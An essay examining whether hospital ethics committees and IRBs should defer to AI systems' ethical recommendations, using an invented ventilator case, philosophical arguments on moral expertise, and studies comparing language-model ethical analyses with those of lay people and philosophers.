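# When human bodies should defer to AI systems on ethical judgment

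## The question and the argument for deferring to an AI

Hospitals and research institutions keep standing committees for ethically hard decisions. A hospital ethics committee advises on questions about particular patients' care, such as whether to stop a treatment, who may speak for a patient who cannot, or what to do when a family and a medical team disagree. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reads the plans for studies on people and approves them, sends them back for changes or rejects them. Either kind of committee can now describe a case to a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language, and get an ethical analysis with a recommendation a minute later. How far should the committee rely on that analysis? Reliance covers any use that affects the decision. Its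 strongest form is deference, which means adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, not because their reasons are persuasive.

Few committee members are ethicists. Hospital committees consist mostly of doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains, often with a lawyer or a member of the public. US federal rules require an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, but they don't require an ethicist. Kusterbeck's *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (2025) quotes Joel Seah, a doctoral candidate in biomedical ethics at the National University of Singapore, as saying that many IRBs have no research ethicist or moral philosopher.

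The committees also differ in power, since an IRB can stop a study by refusing it, while a hospital committee usually only advises. How much that advice counts depends on the hospital. The sociologist Will Schupmann interviewed 31 clinical ethicists in 2021 and found that the authority of their services varied significantly, according to Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* Some of these ethicists avoid verdicts altogether. *Who am I to Say?* (2026), a paper arguing that consultants should give firmer counsel, describes a profession that now mostly withholds its own moral judgments and negotiates between the parties. A model that ends its analysis with a plain "stop" or "continue" may therefore supply a verdict that the committee's own expert declines to give.

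### What an AI's analysis contains

A typical analysis restates the facts, names the rules that may apply, lists considerations (facts about the case that count morally for or against an option) and ends with a verdict, the conclusion about what to do. The considerations often fall under four headings that Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, call the cornerstones of the field: beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm), patient autonomy and justice. Early chatbots already relied on these headings. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh, a bioethicist at Baylor College of Medicine, found that ChatGPT used other ethical frameworks only when a user specifically asked for them, as Kusterbeck reported in *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems* (2024). Some newer designs, such as the Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory framework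 described by Stroud and Sharp (2026) in *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, apply several ethical frameworks to the same clinical case.

Researchers often ask models for simpler answers. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 invented cases and required a yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason. The confidence figure is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, which the team could not check because they set no correct answers for the cases. The study therefore measures what models recommend, but not whether the recommendations are good.

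The analysis also depends on how much of the case the model is given. The scenarios in that study had a median length of 18 words. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, an earlier trial with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, cut its test scenarios to 100 words or fewer because the system could not handle a full research plan. Current models can take in far longer documents, but privacy still limits what a committee may enter into a public tool, and much of what matters in a hospital case exists only in unrecorded conversations.

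An AI system's moral judgments come from its training, not from rules programmed in for particular issues such as the use of ventilators. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including court rulings, clinical guidelines, philosophy papers and arguments between strangers. The model learns which conclusions people tend to draw from which facts, and how they argue for them. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a survey of British doctors, describes such systems as answering from "probabilistic patterns learned during training". In a second round of training, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, or the developer writes down principles and rewards responses that fit them. Many developers do both. The model's verdict on a particular patient therefore reflects both what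 people have written and what one company preferred. The reasons it gives come from the same process, so the fact that a reason is well written is weak evidence that it led to the verdict.

### Who already asks

Doctors often consult AI about medicine. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that more than half of US physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, and that they asked it 30 million questions in one month, by the company's count. A separate survey of 1,000 physicians found that 45 percent use it. These figures don't separate questions about what a doctor ought to do from those about doses and diagnoses.

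The evidence on ethics is thinner than the headlines suggest. Kusterbeck's *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (2024) contains no usage figures. It reports that Craig Klugman, a bioethicist on a Chicago hospital's ethics committee, worries that clinicians will skip the committee and ask a chatbot, whose advice is easier to ignore than a colleague's note in the medical chart. Klugman tested Google's Gemini on simple hypothetical cases and on harder ones based loosely on real events. The model became less certain as the cases became more detailed, and it recommended an ethics consultation each time. Newer models show little of this hesitation, at least when the instructions demand an answer. Mitsuyama and colleagues got a valid yes or no to 897 of their 900 requests.

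Ethics committees still seem to be discussing the idea. Hospital ethics committees around Dresden chose "Ethics consultation in times of ChatGPT" as the topic of their annual meeting in March 2026, according to TU Dresden's *Network meeting of the Dresden Clinical Ethics Committees* (2026). Stroud and Sharp think bioethicists have been more sceptical of these tools than other health professionals, and they describe getting a second opinion from AI on a hard case as a future use. But hospitals have a financial reason to use AI. Even a small consultation service has to recruit, pay and manage specialists, as *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* points out, and a hospital can license software instead.

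Reports of AI use in research ethics review are consistent if one separates office work from ethical judgment. Seah told Kusterbeck in late 2025 that IRBs were not using generative AI to support their reviews. Two months earlier, Univo IRB (2025), a commercial board, had announced an AI-powered workflow, and Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) calls AI a routine part of how research proposals "are prepared and reviewed". Both companies, however, stress administrative tasks. German research ethics committees agreed in November 2026 that AI may assist while humans stay responsible, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported, and are still working out guidelines. So the case for deference concerns a practice that hardly exists openly yet, though it is unknown how often committee members consult chatbots privately.

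### An invented case

The argument uses one made-up case throughout. A patient lies unconscious on a ventilator. The doctors can continue ventilation for two more weeks or stop now. The patient left no written wishes, and the patient's two children disagree about what to do. The hospital's seven-member ethics committee has one trained ethicist and six people who have taken a one-day ethics course. They vote 5 to 2 to advise continuing. The committee has also put the case to an AI system, which recommends stopping.

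The five members and the AI may disagree only about facts or rules, not about morality. The factual questions are how likely the patient is to wake, whether the patient is suffering, and what the patient used to say about illness. The questions about rules include which child, if either, the law allows to decide, and what hospital policy requires before doctors withdraw a ventilator. The moral questions are how large a chance of recovery must be to justify two more weeks of intensive treatment, and how much one child's memory of a conversation should count. If the AI assumed a 2 percent chance of waking while the five members assumed 15 percent, they might agree on every moral point and still reach opposite verdicts. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs a hospital ethics center in Washington, told Kusterbeck that talking to patients, families and staff very often resolves disputes that had seemed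 entrenched, or turns up a fact that changes the answer.

Deference may suit one part of the case and not another. Anyone can check a claim about the law or hospital policy against the text, so a committee takes a limited risk by relying on the AI there. Forecasts of recovery can in principle be checked against outcomes, but a forecast of death comes true when doctors act on it and switch off the ventilator. For the moral part, there is mostly no agreed set of correct answers against which to score judgments. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, a research regulation specialist quoted by Kusterbeck, divides the work of IRBs along similar lines: AI can check that a submission is complete and that reviewers have considered every applicable framework and regulation, and people should make the judgments that depend on context.

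### Four degrees of reliance

The committee in the ventilator case could use AI in very different ways. In the most limited, the AI lists considerations and the committee votes as before. The list might include the fact that nobody has asked either child how the patient talked about a relative's long illness. Members can judge each item for themselves, so the list can be useful even if they don't trust the AI's conclusion. They still need some trust that the list is complete, because they can't tell from reading it what the AI left out.

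The committee could go further and count the AI's verdict as one opinion. If that opinion counted as one vote, the tally would become 5 to 3, and the advice would still be to continue.

A default rule reverses the result, because the AI's verdict stands unless the committee gives reasons against it. The AI advises stopping, so the five members must write down why that would be wrong. The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a reason. If "we give more weight to the chance of recovery" is enough, the majority only has to write one extra paragraph. If someone outside the committee must find the reason convincing, the AI comes close to deciding the case. Existing proposals for research ethics could develop into something like this. A question-and-answer piece on one of them, *Chat-IRB?*, describes a language model that would check a board's consistency using summaries of its past decisions.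 If the board then had to justify each departure from the model's findings, it would be working under a default rule.

Finally, the AI's verdict could be binding, in which case the committee would advise stopping whatever its members think. The verdict would still bind only the committee, and the doctors may be free to ignore the committee's advice.

Deference in the strict sense begins with the default rule, under which a committee with no reasons of its own against the AI's verdict adopts it simply because the AI gave it. But a committee's practice can differ from its written rule. Six people with a day's training may hear the AI's "one opinion" and change their votes to match it. Brian Earp, a bioethicist who worked with Seah on the Chat-IRB proposal, warned in Kusterbeck's article that such tools could tempt committees to rely too heavily on automation.

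### The argument in five premises

Why would anyone want the committee to go beyond the list? The best case for it rests on reliability, meaning how often a judge reaches the better-supported answer on a given kind of question. It runs as follows:

1. Some ethical judgments are more reliable than others.
2. On this question the AI is more reliable than the committee.
3. The committee has good grounds to believe that.
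4. A body should give more weight to the more reliable judge.
5. Nothing else outweighs this.

If all five hold, the committee should let the AI's verdict prevail over its own vote and advise stopping.

The argument requires only that the AI judge this sort of question better than this committee does. The AI need not be wise, or even good at ethics by any absolute standard. High marks on a general ethics exam would not show that it is better than the committee, and neither would outperforming the average member, since five people who agree may be more reliable together than any of them alone.

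Premise 3 adds a requirement to premise 2, although it is easy to overlook because the two sound alike. An adviser can be excellent without anyone being in a position to know it, and a committee that followed such an adviser blindly would be right by luck. The committee's lack of training makes premise 2 more plausible, since six beginners are easy to outperform, but it also makes premise 3 harder to satisfy. The committees that would gain most from a better judge are often poorly placed to recognize one. In Seah's comparison with medicine, a doctor has the education to criticize an AI's treatment recommendation, whereas IRB members may lack the expertise to question an ethical one.

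The five premises aren't specific to machines, either. If we replace "the AI" with "the trained ethicist", they become an argument for letting one member overrule the other six. Anyone who finds that unacceptable, while granting that the ethicist is the best judge on the committee, already rejects premise 4 or premise 5 and should say which. Perhaps a committee exists to consider several points of view, and loses its purpose when one of them always wins.

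The lighter degrees of reliance require much less of the argument. A list of considerations from the AI is worth having if it sometimes includes something the seven members missed, even if the AI's verdicts are worse than theirs. Counting the AI's verdict as one opinion requires that it carry some information the members lack. Only the default rule and the binding verdict require something like the whole argument, and for those it matters which premise fails. If the AI is less reliable than the committee, a better model could change the answer. If the committee cannot tell which is more reliable, the remedy is testing. If the hospital owes the two children a decision from people who can answer for it, and that duty outweighs a gain in reliability, no improvement in the AI will justify deferring to it.

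## What it means for an ethical judgment to be reliable

The argument for deference assumes that some ethical judgments are more reliable than others. Hardly anyone would deny this about extreme cases, such as a doctor who wants to switch off a patient's ventilator because of the football team the patient supports. But the argument also requires that some judges regularly do better on cases where sensible people disagree. Such judges would have moral expertise, meaning they would be clearly more reliable than most people on moral questions. Philosophers have disputed for more than fifty years whether anyone has such expertise.

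### The case for moral expertise

In the mid-20th century, several leading British philosophers thought philosophy couldn't tell anyone what to do. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false, as Peter Singer recalled in the lecture *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). Singer had argued against this view of philosophy in *Moral Experts* (1972). He said that deciding what one ought to do takes work, because one has to gather facts, pick out the relevant ones, combine them with one's basic moral views and watch for bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, needs to know how much animals can suffer and how farms treat them, and has to allow for the fact that they enjoy meat. A person who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a sound conclusion more often than a person with neither.

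Gilbert Ryle objected that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so being honest doesn't make someone an expert. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. Someone who is overpaid by a rich man could tell him or give the money to famine relief, and caring about both honesty and the starving doesn't settle which to do. All seven members of the ventilator committee presumably care about the patient, and they still split 5 to 2.

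Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary experience. People who face a hard decision look up facts, think of comparable cases and talk to friends, because they expect to judge better afterwards. If preparation can make people better judges than they were before, someone who has prepared far more than they have can be a better judge than they are. Lohmar adds that an expert must do better than chance, since being better than the average person would mean little if the average person were badly biased.

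This argument is a better reason to trust people who have prepared than to trust a particular profession. A philosopher may have spent years on end-of-life ethics, but the committee can talk to the two children. Training may also do less to improve intuitions, the immediate reactions on which much moral argument relies. Regina Rini defends the claim that philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable, by analogy with training in mathematics and physics. But mathematics students practise on problems with known answers, which ethics students mostly can't do.

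Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, extend the idea to machines. On their account, a moral expert is anyone who knows what people ought to do, or who can at least help others see what they have good moral reasons to do. A machine could meet the second condition. Their example is SocrAI, a proposed chatbot that would supply facts and point out unclear concepts and faulty logic without taking a moral position. They leave open whether SocrAI would understand anything, because it could improve its user's understanding either way.

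That supports giving the ventilator committee a list of considerations, but not following an AI that recommends stopping, because SocrAI would issue no verdicts, and Rodríguez-López and Rueda reject uncritical deference even to the best system of this kind. They also cite the philosopher Julia Driver, who separates skill at reaching true moral judgments from skill at analysing morality, so an AI could be excellent at analysis but mediocre at verdicts.

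### Objections to moral expertise

Expertise seems to require facts, and many people doubt that ethics has any. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that this objection assumes without proof that there are no moral facts, which moral realists dispute. They add that people rank judgments even in fields without independent facts, such as film criticism. The comparison shows that expertise doesn't require independent facts, but it doesn't show what the rankings are based on. A film critic is useful mainly to readers who share the critic's standards.

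Moral philosophers also disagree with one another. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think critics exaggerate this disagreement, because different moral theories often recommend the same action and many disputes are about facts. Both points are fair, but philosophers agree most on questions where a committee needs no help, such as whether causing pointless suffering is wrong. On a hard yes-or-no question, disagreement limits how reliable the experts can be on average. If half of them say "stop" and half say "continue", exactly half are right, whichever answer is correct. If they split 70 to 30, at most 70 percent are right. Some individual experts may do much better, but we can't tell which ones from the split.

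One objection is that outsiders can't tell who the experts are, since no licence certifies good moral judgment. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that non-experts can still recognize a good argument and see how people fare when they follow someone's advice. They also borrow an example of a hot-tempered person with a calm friend. The friend's first reaction regularly matches what the hot-tempered person comes to think two days later, which is evidence, without any outside standard, that the friend has better judgment. A committee could similarly record which of an adviser's verdicts its members came to accept on reflection. It would have to rule out that the adviser had simply persuaded them, which six members with a day's training may find difficult.

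### Reliability under three views of moral truth

Whether a judge is reliable depends on which answers are better supported, and that depends on what, if anything, makes a moral answer true.

If moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks, a reliable judge is one whose verdicts are usually true. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because there is nowhere to look up whether stopping a patient's ventilator was right. Agreement among many judges is some evidence that a verdict is true, but they may all have learned the same mistake, as when many respected people defended slavery.

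If moral truth depends on a society's values, a judge is reliable if its verdicts follow from those values and the facts of the case. Surveys of those values then become relevant evidence. But the committee has to decide whether to use the values of the country, the town or the patient's religious community. A language model trained on writing from many countries and then adjusted by one company may not match any of them. The same model could be reliable in one hospital but not in another.

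If there is no moral truth, reliability can't mean being right about it. But people still hold values, and they can be wrong about facts or contradict themselves. Singer's lecture has an example close to the ventilator case. The traditional doctrine of the sanctity of life treats all human lives as equal in worth, whatever their quality. Yet it allows doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness, on the ground that the respirator is an "extraordinary" means. Singer argues that this exception secretly relies on a judgment about quality of life. A committee member who accepts his argument must revise one of these views, and could do so by concluding that withdrawal is always wrong. On this view, a judge is reliable for a person if the judge often reaches the verdict that person would keep after correcting such mistakes.

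### Errors by anyone's standards

A committee can't wait for philosophers to choose among these views, and it may not have to. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with mistakes that people recognize whatever they think about moral truth: ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias. Almost everyone criticizes other people's moral judgments for these mistakes, so calling them errors imposes no outside standard. Other things equal, a judge who makes fewer of them is a better judge under all three views.

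Ethics committees make such errors too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that members rarely have time to review all the relevant information, that meetings are often too short for everyone to speak fully, and that members may listen more to some colleagues than to others with equally good points. If the five members who want to continue ventilation misread the patient's chance of waking as 15 percent when the neurologist put it at 2 percent, their verdict is worse supported than it looks, and they would agree once someone showed them the report.

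The two philosophers propose to build an AI around this idea, with kidney transplants as the test case. They first ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should decide who gets a scarce kidney. In their early surveys, most people accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success, and rejected race, religion and wealth. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and dependent children. Participants then choose between invented patients, and a machine-learning program estimates from those choices how much weight each participant gives each fact.

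The last step is to correct for error. Researchers can give participants more information and see whether their choices change. They can also describe each patient by three facts, then six, then nine. If someone gives great weight to a fact only when there are nine, confusion may be the cause, although the added facts may also have changed how much that one matters. The finished system would predict what a surgeon would decide if informed, clear-headed and impartial. A surgeon woken at 3 a.m. to allocate a kidney could compare that prediction with their first impression and, if the two differed, reconsider or call the ethics committee.

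A general-purpose language model, by contrast, has not been trained on this committee's judgments and then corrected for the committee's errors, so its "stop" doesn't predict what the five members would say if they avoided those errors. It may avoid some of their mistakes and make others, because it may draw on much more of the medical literature but have much less information about this patient, and it may have its own biases. Premise 2 therefore requires comparing the model's errors with the committee's. A judge that makes fewer errors is still better only on average, because two mistakes can cancel out in a particular case.

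### When the values themselves conflict

Suppose all seven members and the AI had the same facts, reasoned carefully and had no stake in the outcome. They could still disagree about whether a 2 percent chance of waking justifies two more weeks of intensive treatment. Some would think a small chance of getting a life back outweighs a great deal of discomfort, and others would think the treatment imposes a heavy burden for almost nothing.

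In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's experience, people are better at saying which facts matter than how much each one matters. The weights also change with the context. Having five children may count in favour of giving a patient a kidney, but perhaps not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. A program may learn how a given person handles such combinations without showing that the person handles them correctly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat even an ideal observer's judgment only as evidence of what is right.

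People can also disagree about what counts as a bias. Singer regards giving extra weight to members of our own species as a prejudice like racism, while most people regard it as ordinary decency. In the ventilator case, one member may call the majority's hope wishful thinking, while the majority may call it respect for life. If the hope rests on a wrong estimate of the odds, the majority are mistaken by their own standards. If they know the odds and still think the chance worth taking, calling their hope a bias just restates the moral disagreement.

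The first premise therefore holds for a narrower class of disputes than the argument for deference needs. One judge can be more reliable than another when they disagree because of facts, logic or an acknowledged prejudice. When they disagree only about how to weigh values, a committee that doubts there is an independent moral truth can't clearly say what it would mean for either to be more reliable. A committee that believes in such a truth can say that one judge is closer to it, but would struggle to find out which.

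### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even on questions with a widely accepted answer, a good test score may be weak evidence of how a model will judge the next case. Suppose the accepted answer in a set of test cases is to stop ventilation for every patient over 80 and to continue it for everyone else. A model could score perfectly by using age alone, but it would wrongly continue ventilation for a 30-year-old who had signed a clear refusal. Many different rules fit any finite set of answers, and those rules can give different answers in new cases.

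In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* centred on this problem. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations (University of Alabama at Birmingham, UAB Reporter, 2026). They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the question of whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Inferring competence from performance is safer with people, because no one has read all the published ethics exams and the commentary on their answers.

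Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, show how a model's test performance can mislead. They kept each dilemma and each person's demographic identity the same, and changed only whether the identity was stated or implied. For example, one hospital chart might call the patient an immigrant, while another might mention a foreign birthplace and an interpreter. When the identity was only implied, harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points and the ranking of the models by safety changed. The rise persisted when models inferred the identity correctly, so they hadn't simply missed the clue. The effect is modest, but a fairness test that used only explicit labels would have missed it.

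Haas and colleagues want tests that a model can't pass from memory. Some would use new, deliberately awkward cases, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relies on surface resemblance could mistake this for incest. Other tests would put the same case in different words and formats, or change one fact at a time. For example, a competent model should recognize that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, and that the day of the week makes no difference. Minty (2026), in the newsletter *Minty's Week in AI*, lists two more of their proposals: checking whether the model keeps its answer when the user pushes back, and asking for a trace of how the model reached it.

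The argument for deference is based only on reliability, so the ventilator committee needs competence only as evidence that good results on past cases will carry over to this one. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that current AI systems don't have this competence. The argument about testing supports the weaker conclusion that existing tests haven't shown that they do.

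### The trouble with scoring verdicts

Most researchers have nevertheless scored models on their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on ethics. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid online workers or experts. Only 33 asked for justifications, and none checked whether a model's verdict depended on the justification it gave.

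Snoswell and colleagues object that most complicated moral questions have more than one reasonable answer. Turning people's opinions into an answer key then requires some way of combining them, and the result may be inconsistent. Suppose, for example, that three raters judge the ventilator case, and all of them think doctors should stop only if recovery is very unlikely and the patient would have refused further treatment.

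| | Recovery very unlikely? | Patient would refuse? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for stopping and still rejects stopping. A model that reasoned by the raters' own rule would therefore have to disagree with the majority on at least one of the three questions, and that answer would be counted as wrong.

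The cases are also too tidy. In nearly all the papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts and summarized them in a short description. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work and then testing the model on the last 1 percent. Only three papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. That may be the most useful skill in the ventilator case if nobody has yet asked the children the right question.

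Snoswell and colleagues would look for four marks of a reasonable judge rather than a single correct verdict. Such a judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard is sensible for deciding whether an adviser is fit to consult, but much less helpful for deciding whom to follow. "Stop" and "continue" both seem to fall within the acceptable range for the ventilator patient, so the AI and the committee could both meet this standard while giving opposite advice.

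### Evidence without an answer key

A committee can still gather indirect evidence by comparing the AI's analyses with those of ordinary people and trained ethicists, ideally using raters who don't know which is which. The conclusions it can draw depend on which part of the analysis the comparison tests. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides moral reasoning into finding relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action. It reports that leading models cover 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in experts' scoring guides, a result that concerns the first two steps. Scoring by agreement with experts is also limited because it rewards a model for copying the experts' mistakes and penalizes it for reasoning better than they do.

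Researchers can measure a model's consistency without experts. They can reword a case without changing its meaning and compare the answers. If the model answers "stop" to 70 percent of the rewordings and "continue" to the rest, it is right at most 70 percent of the time, just as a split among experts limits their average accuracy. Researchers can also compare answers to different questions. A model that ranks the patient's wishes above two more weeks of life, and two more weeks above peace in the family, should rank the patient's wishes above peace in the family. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for this property, called transitivity.

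Seth Lazar describes a more elaborate check in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ordered so that the reason for choosing each statement was stronger than the last, and had models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the reason for choosing it strengthens. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on this test, compared with 10 percent for a model that had only learned to predict text. But consistency is easy to achieve without good judgment, since a machine that always answered "continue" would be perfectly consistent.

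Testing whether a model responds to the right facts would expose that machine. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes tests that highlight the relevant facts in advance, and its experiments included cases padded with irrelevant detail. A committee could run a small version on the ventilator case by adding a signed refusal of treatment, raising the chance of waking from 2 to 60 percent, or changing the day of the week. The refusal should move a model towards stopping treatment, the better prognosis should move it towards continuing, and the day should make no difference. People who would vote differently on the original case can mostly agree on these directions, which makes sensitivity easier to test than verdicts. They may still disagree about how likely waking must be before treatment should continue, and the test doesn't settle that. A model that recommends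 continuing above a 5 percent chance and one that does so only above 20 percent would both pass.

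## How AI ethical analysis compares with that of the public and of philosophers

Premise 2 compares an AI with people, so no test of the AI alone can establish it. Researchers began making such comparisons soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In most of the early studies, they asked members of the public which of two answers they preferred, without telling them that an AI had written one. In later studies, they broke the analysis into separate skills, or scored it against points that philosophers thought a good answer should include.

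### Blind ratings

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral explanations by GPT-4 with explanations by students in an introductory philosophy course. Both were given ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, from a robbery at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral, and explained why each act was or wasn't wrong. The researchers kept the best student explanation of each act. GPT-4 answered once per act. A sample of 299 US adults, chosen to resemble the population, compared the answers in pairs on ten qualities. Nearly all assumed that people had written every answer.

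Raters judged GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the student's, and agreed with them more often. Of the ten pairs of answers, the typical rater found GPT-4's more intelligent in three more pairs than the student's. They rated the two equally on compassion. Once told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, most raters could tell which.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-4 was compared with beginners, and many of the pairs concerned acts, such as armed robbery, that almost nobody thinks are acceptable. On those pairs, raters were comparing explanations of a verdict they already shared.

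Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated the advice, which covered 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and saw no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a companion study, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though by small margins. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

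GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School avoided that problem by using 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*). They gave GPT-4 one sample of Appiah's writing to imitate so that its advice would sound like his. Their raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

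On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the raters' scores for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ reliably. When they had to choose, the online participants picked GPT-4's advice 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the business students 51.3 percent. Only the online participants' preference was clearly above half. Only 11 experts made these choices, and the margin of error on their figure runs from about 34 to 75 percent, so they may have preferred either adviser. These ratings date from autumn 2023, before the headlines of July 2026.

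### Style and labels

*Attributions toward artificial agents* drew a direct reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, whose title states its thesis. The robbery answers make this plausible. The student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both answers condemn the harm to an innocent person and the motive behind it, but GPT-4's reads like a textbook. GPT-4's answers were also longer on average, at 405 characters to the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate, since readers judge the quality of a thought partly by its wording.

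Imitating Appiah's style reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because GPT-4 may still have written more smoothly or persuasively than Appiah. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* that Appiah attributes the Wharton result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. If Appiah is right, readers liked GPT-4's advice partly because it was close to what they already believed, and that closeness counts in the advice's favor mainly if moral truth depends on a society's values.

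Labels affect ratings as well. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas, and preferred to ask ChatGPT instead of a human expert in 27.4 percent of cases. Another group read advice from both with correct labels, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 percent. The last group read the same advice without labels, and chose the AI's in 53.7 percent. The first two figures are hard to compare because the first group was asked whom they would rather consult, and the second which advice was more useful. But the two groups that read the advice answered the same question about the same text, so the labels alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

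Psychologists at the University of Kent found the same bias. Shryock's *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* reports that people preferred human advisers even when an AI gave identical advice. According to the university's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, participants also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, or more inclined to judge acts by their total benefit and harm, and trusted them less for it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of whether a person had actually written them.

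But distrust doesn't stop people from following AI advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted advice that came with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whether the researchers credited it to a chatbot or to a human adviser.

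Ratings by lay people can show that an AI's advice is clear, acceptable and convincing to people like the raters, and they can identify answers that are obviously bad. They can't show that an AI picks the better-supported verdict when informed people disagree, because the raters have no way to check that. Most members of the ventilator committee can't check it either, so if they try out an AI and like its answers, that adds only a few more ratings of the same kind.

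### Published cases and cluttered ones

Kilov and colleagues asked each respondent, human or AI, to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help. In the ventilator case, a respondent might list the patient's chance of waking and the children's conflicting memories, give them 60 and 40 points, explain why both matter, recommend an option, and ask whether the patient ever spoke to a family doctor about life support.

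The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. Six models answered them, and 22 members of the public answered three each. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer, which favoured the humans. Then 590 other members of the public read the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five skills.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turned these choices into scores, with the lay answers fixed at zero. A score of +0.33 means raters would prefer the AI model's answer to the lay one about 58 times in 100, and a score of −0.35 means about 41 times in 100. No AI model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any skill, and every AI model did significantly better on at least one.

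The second experiment used harder cases, everyday stories that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers took the stories from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded wording, and asked an independent moral philosopher to choose 12. Professional philosophers also answered them, and 586 new raters compared all the answers. The models' lead disappeared, as shown in the table, which lists only statistically significant differences from the lay answers.

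| Skill | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek V3 +0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | None |
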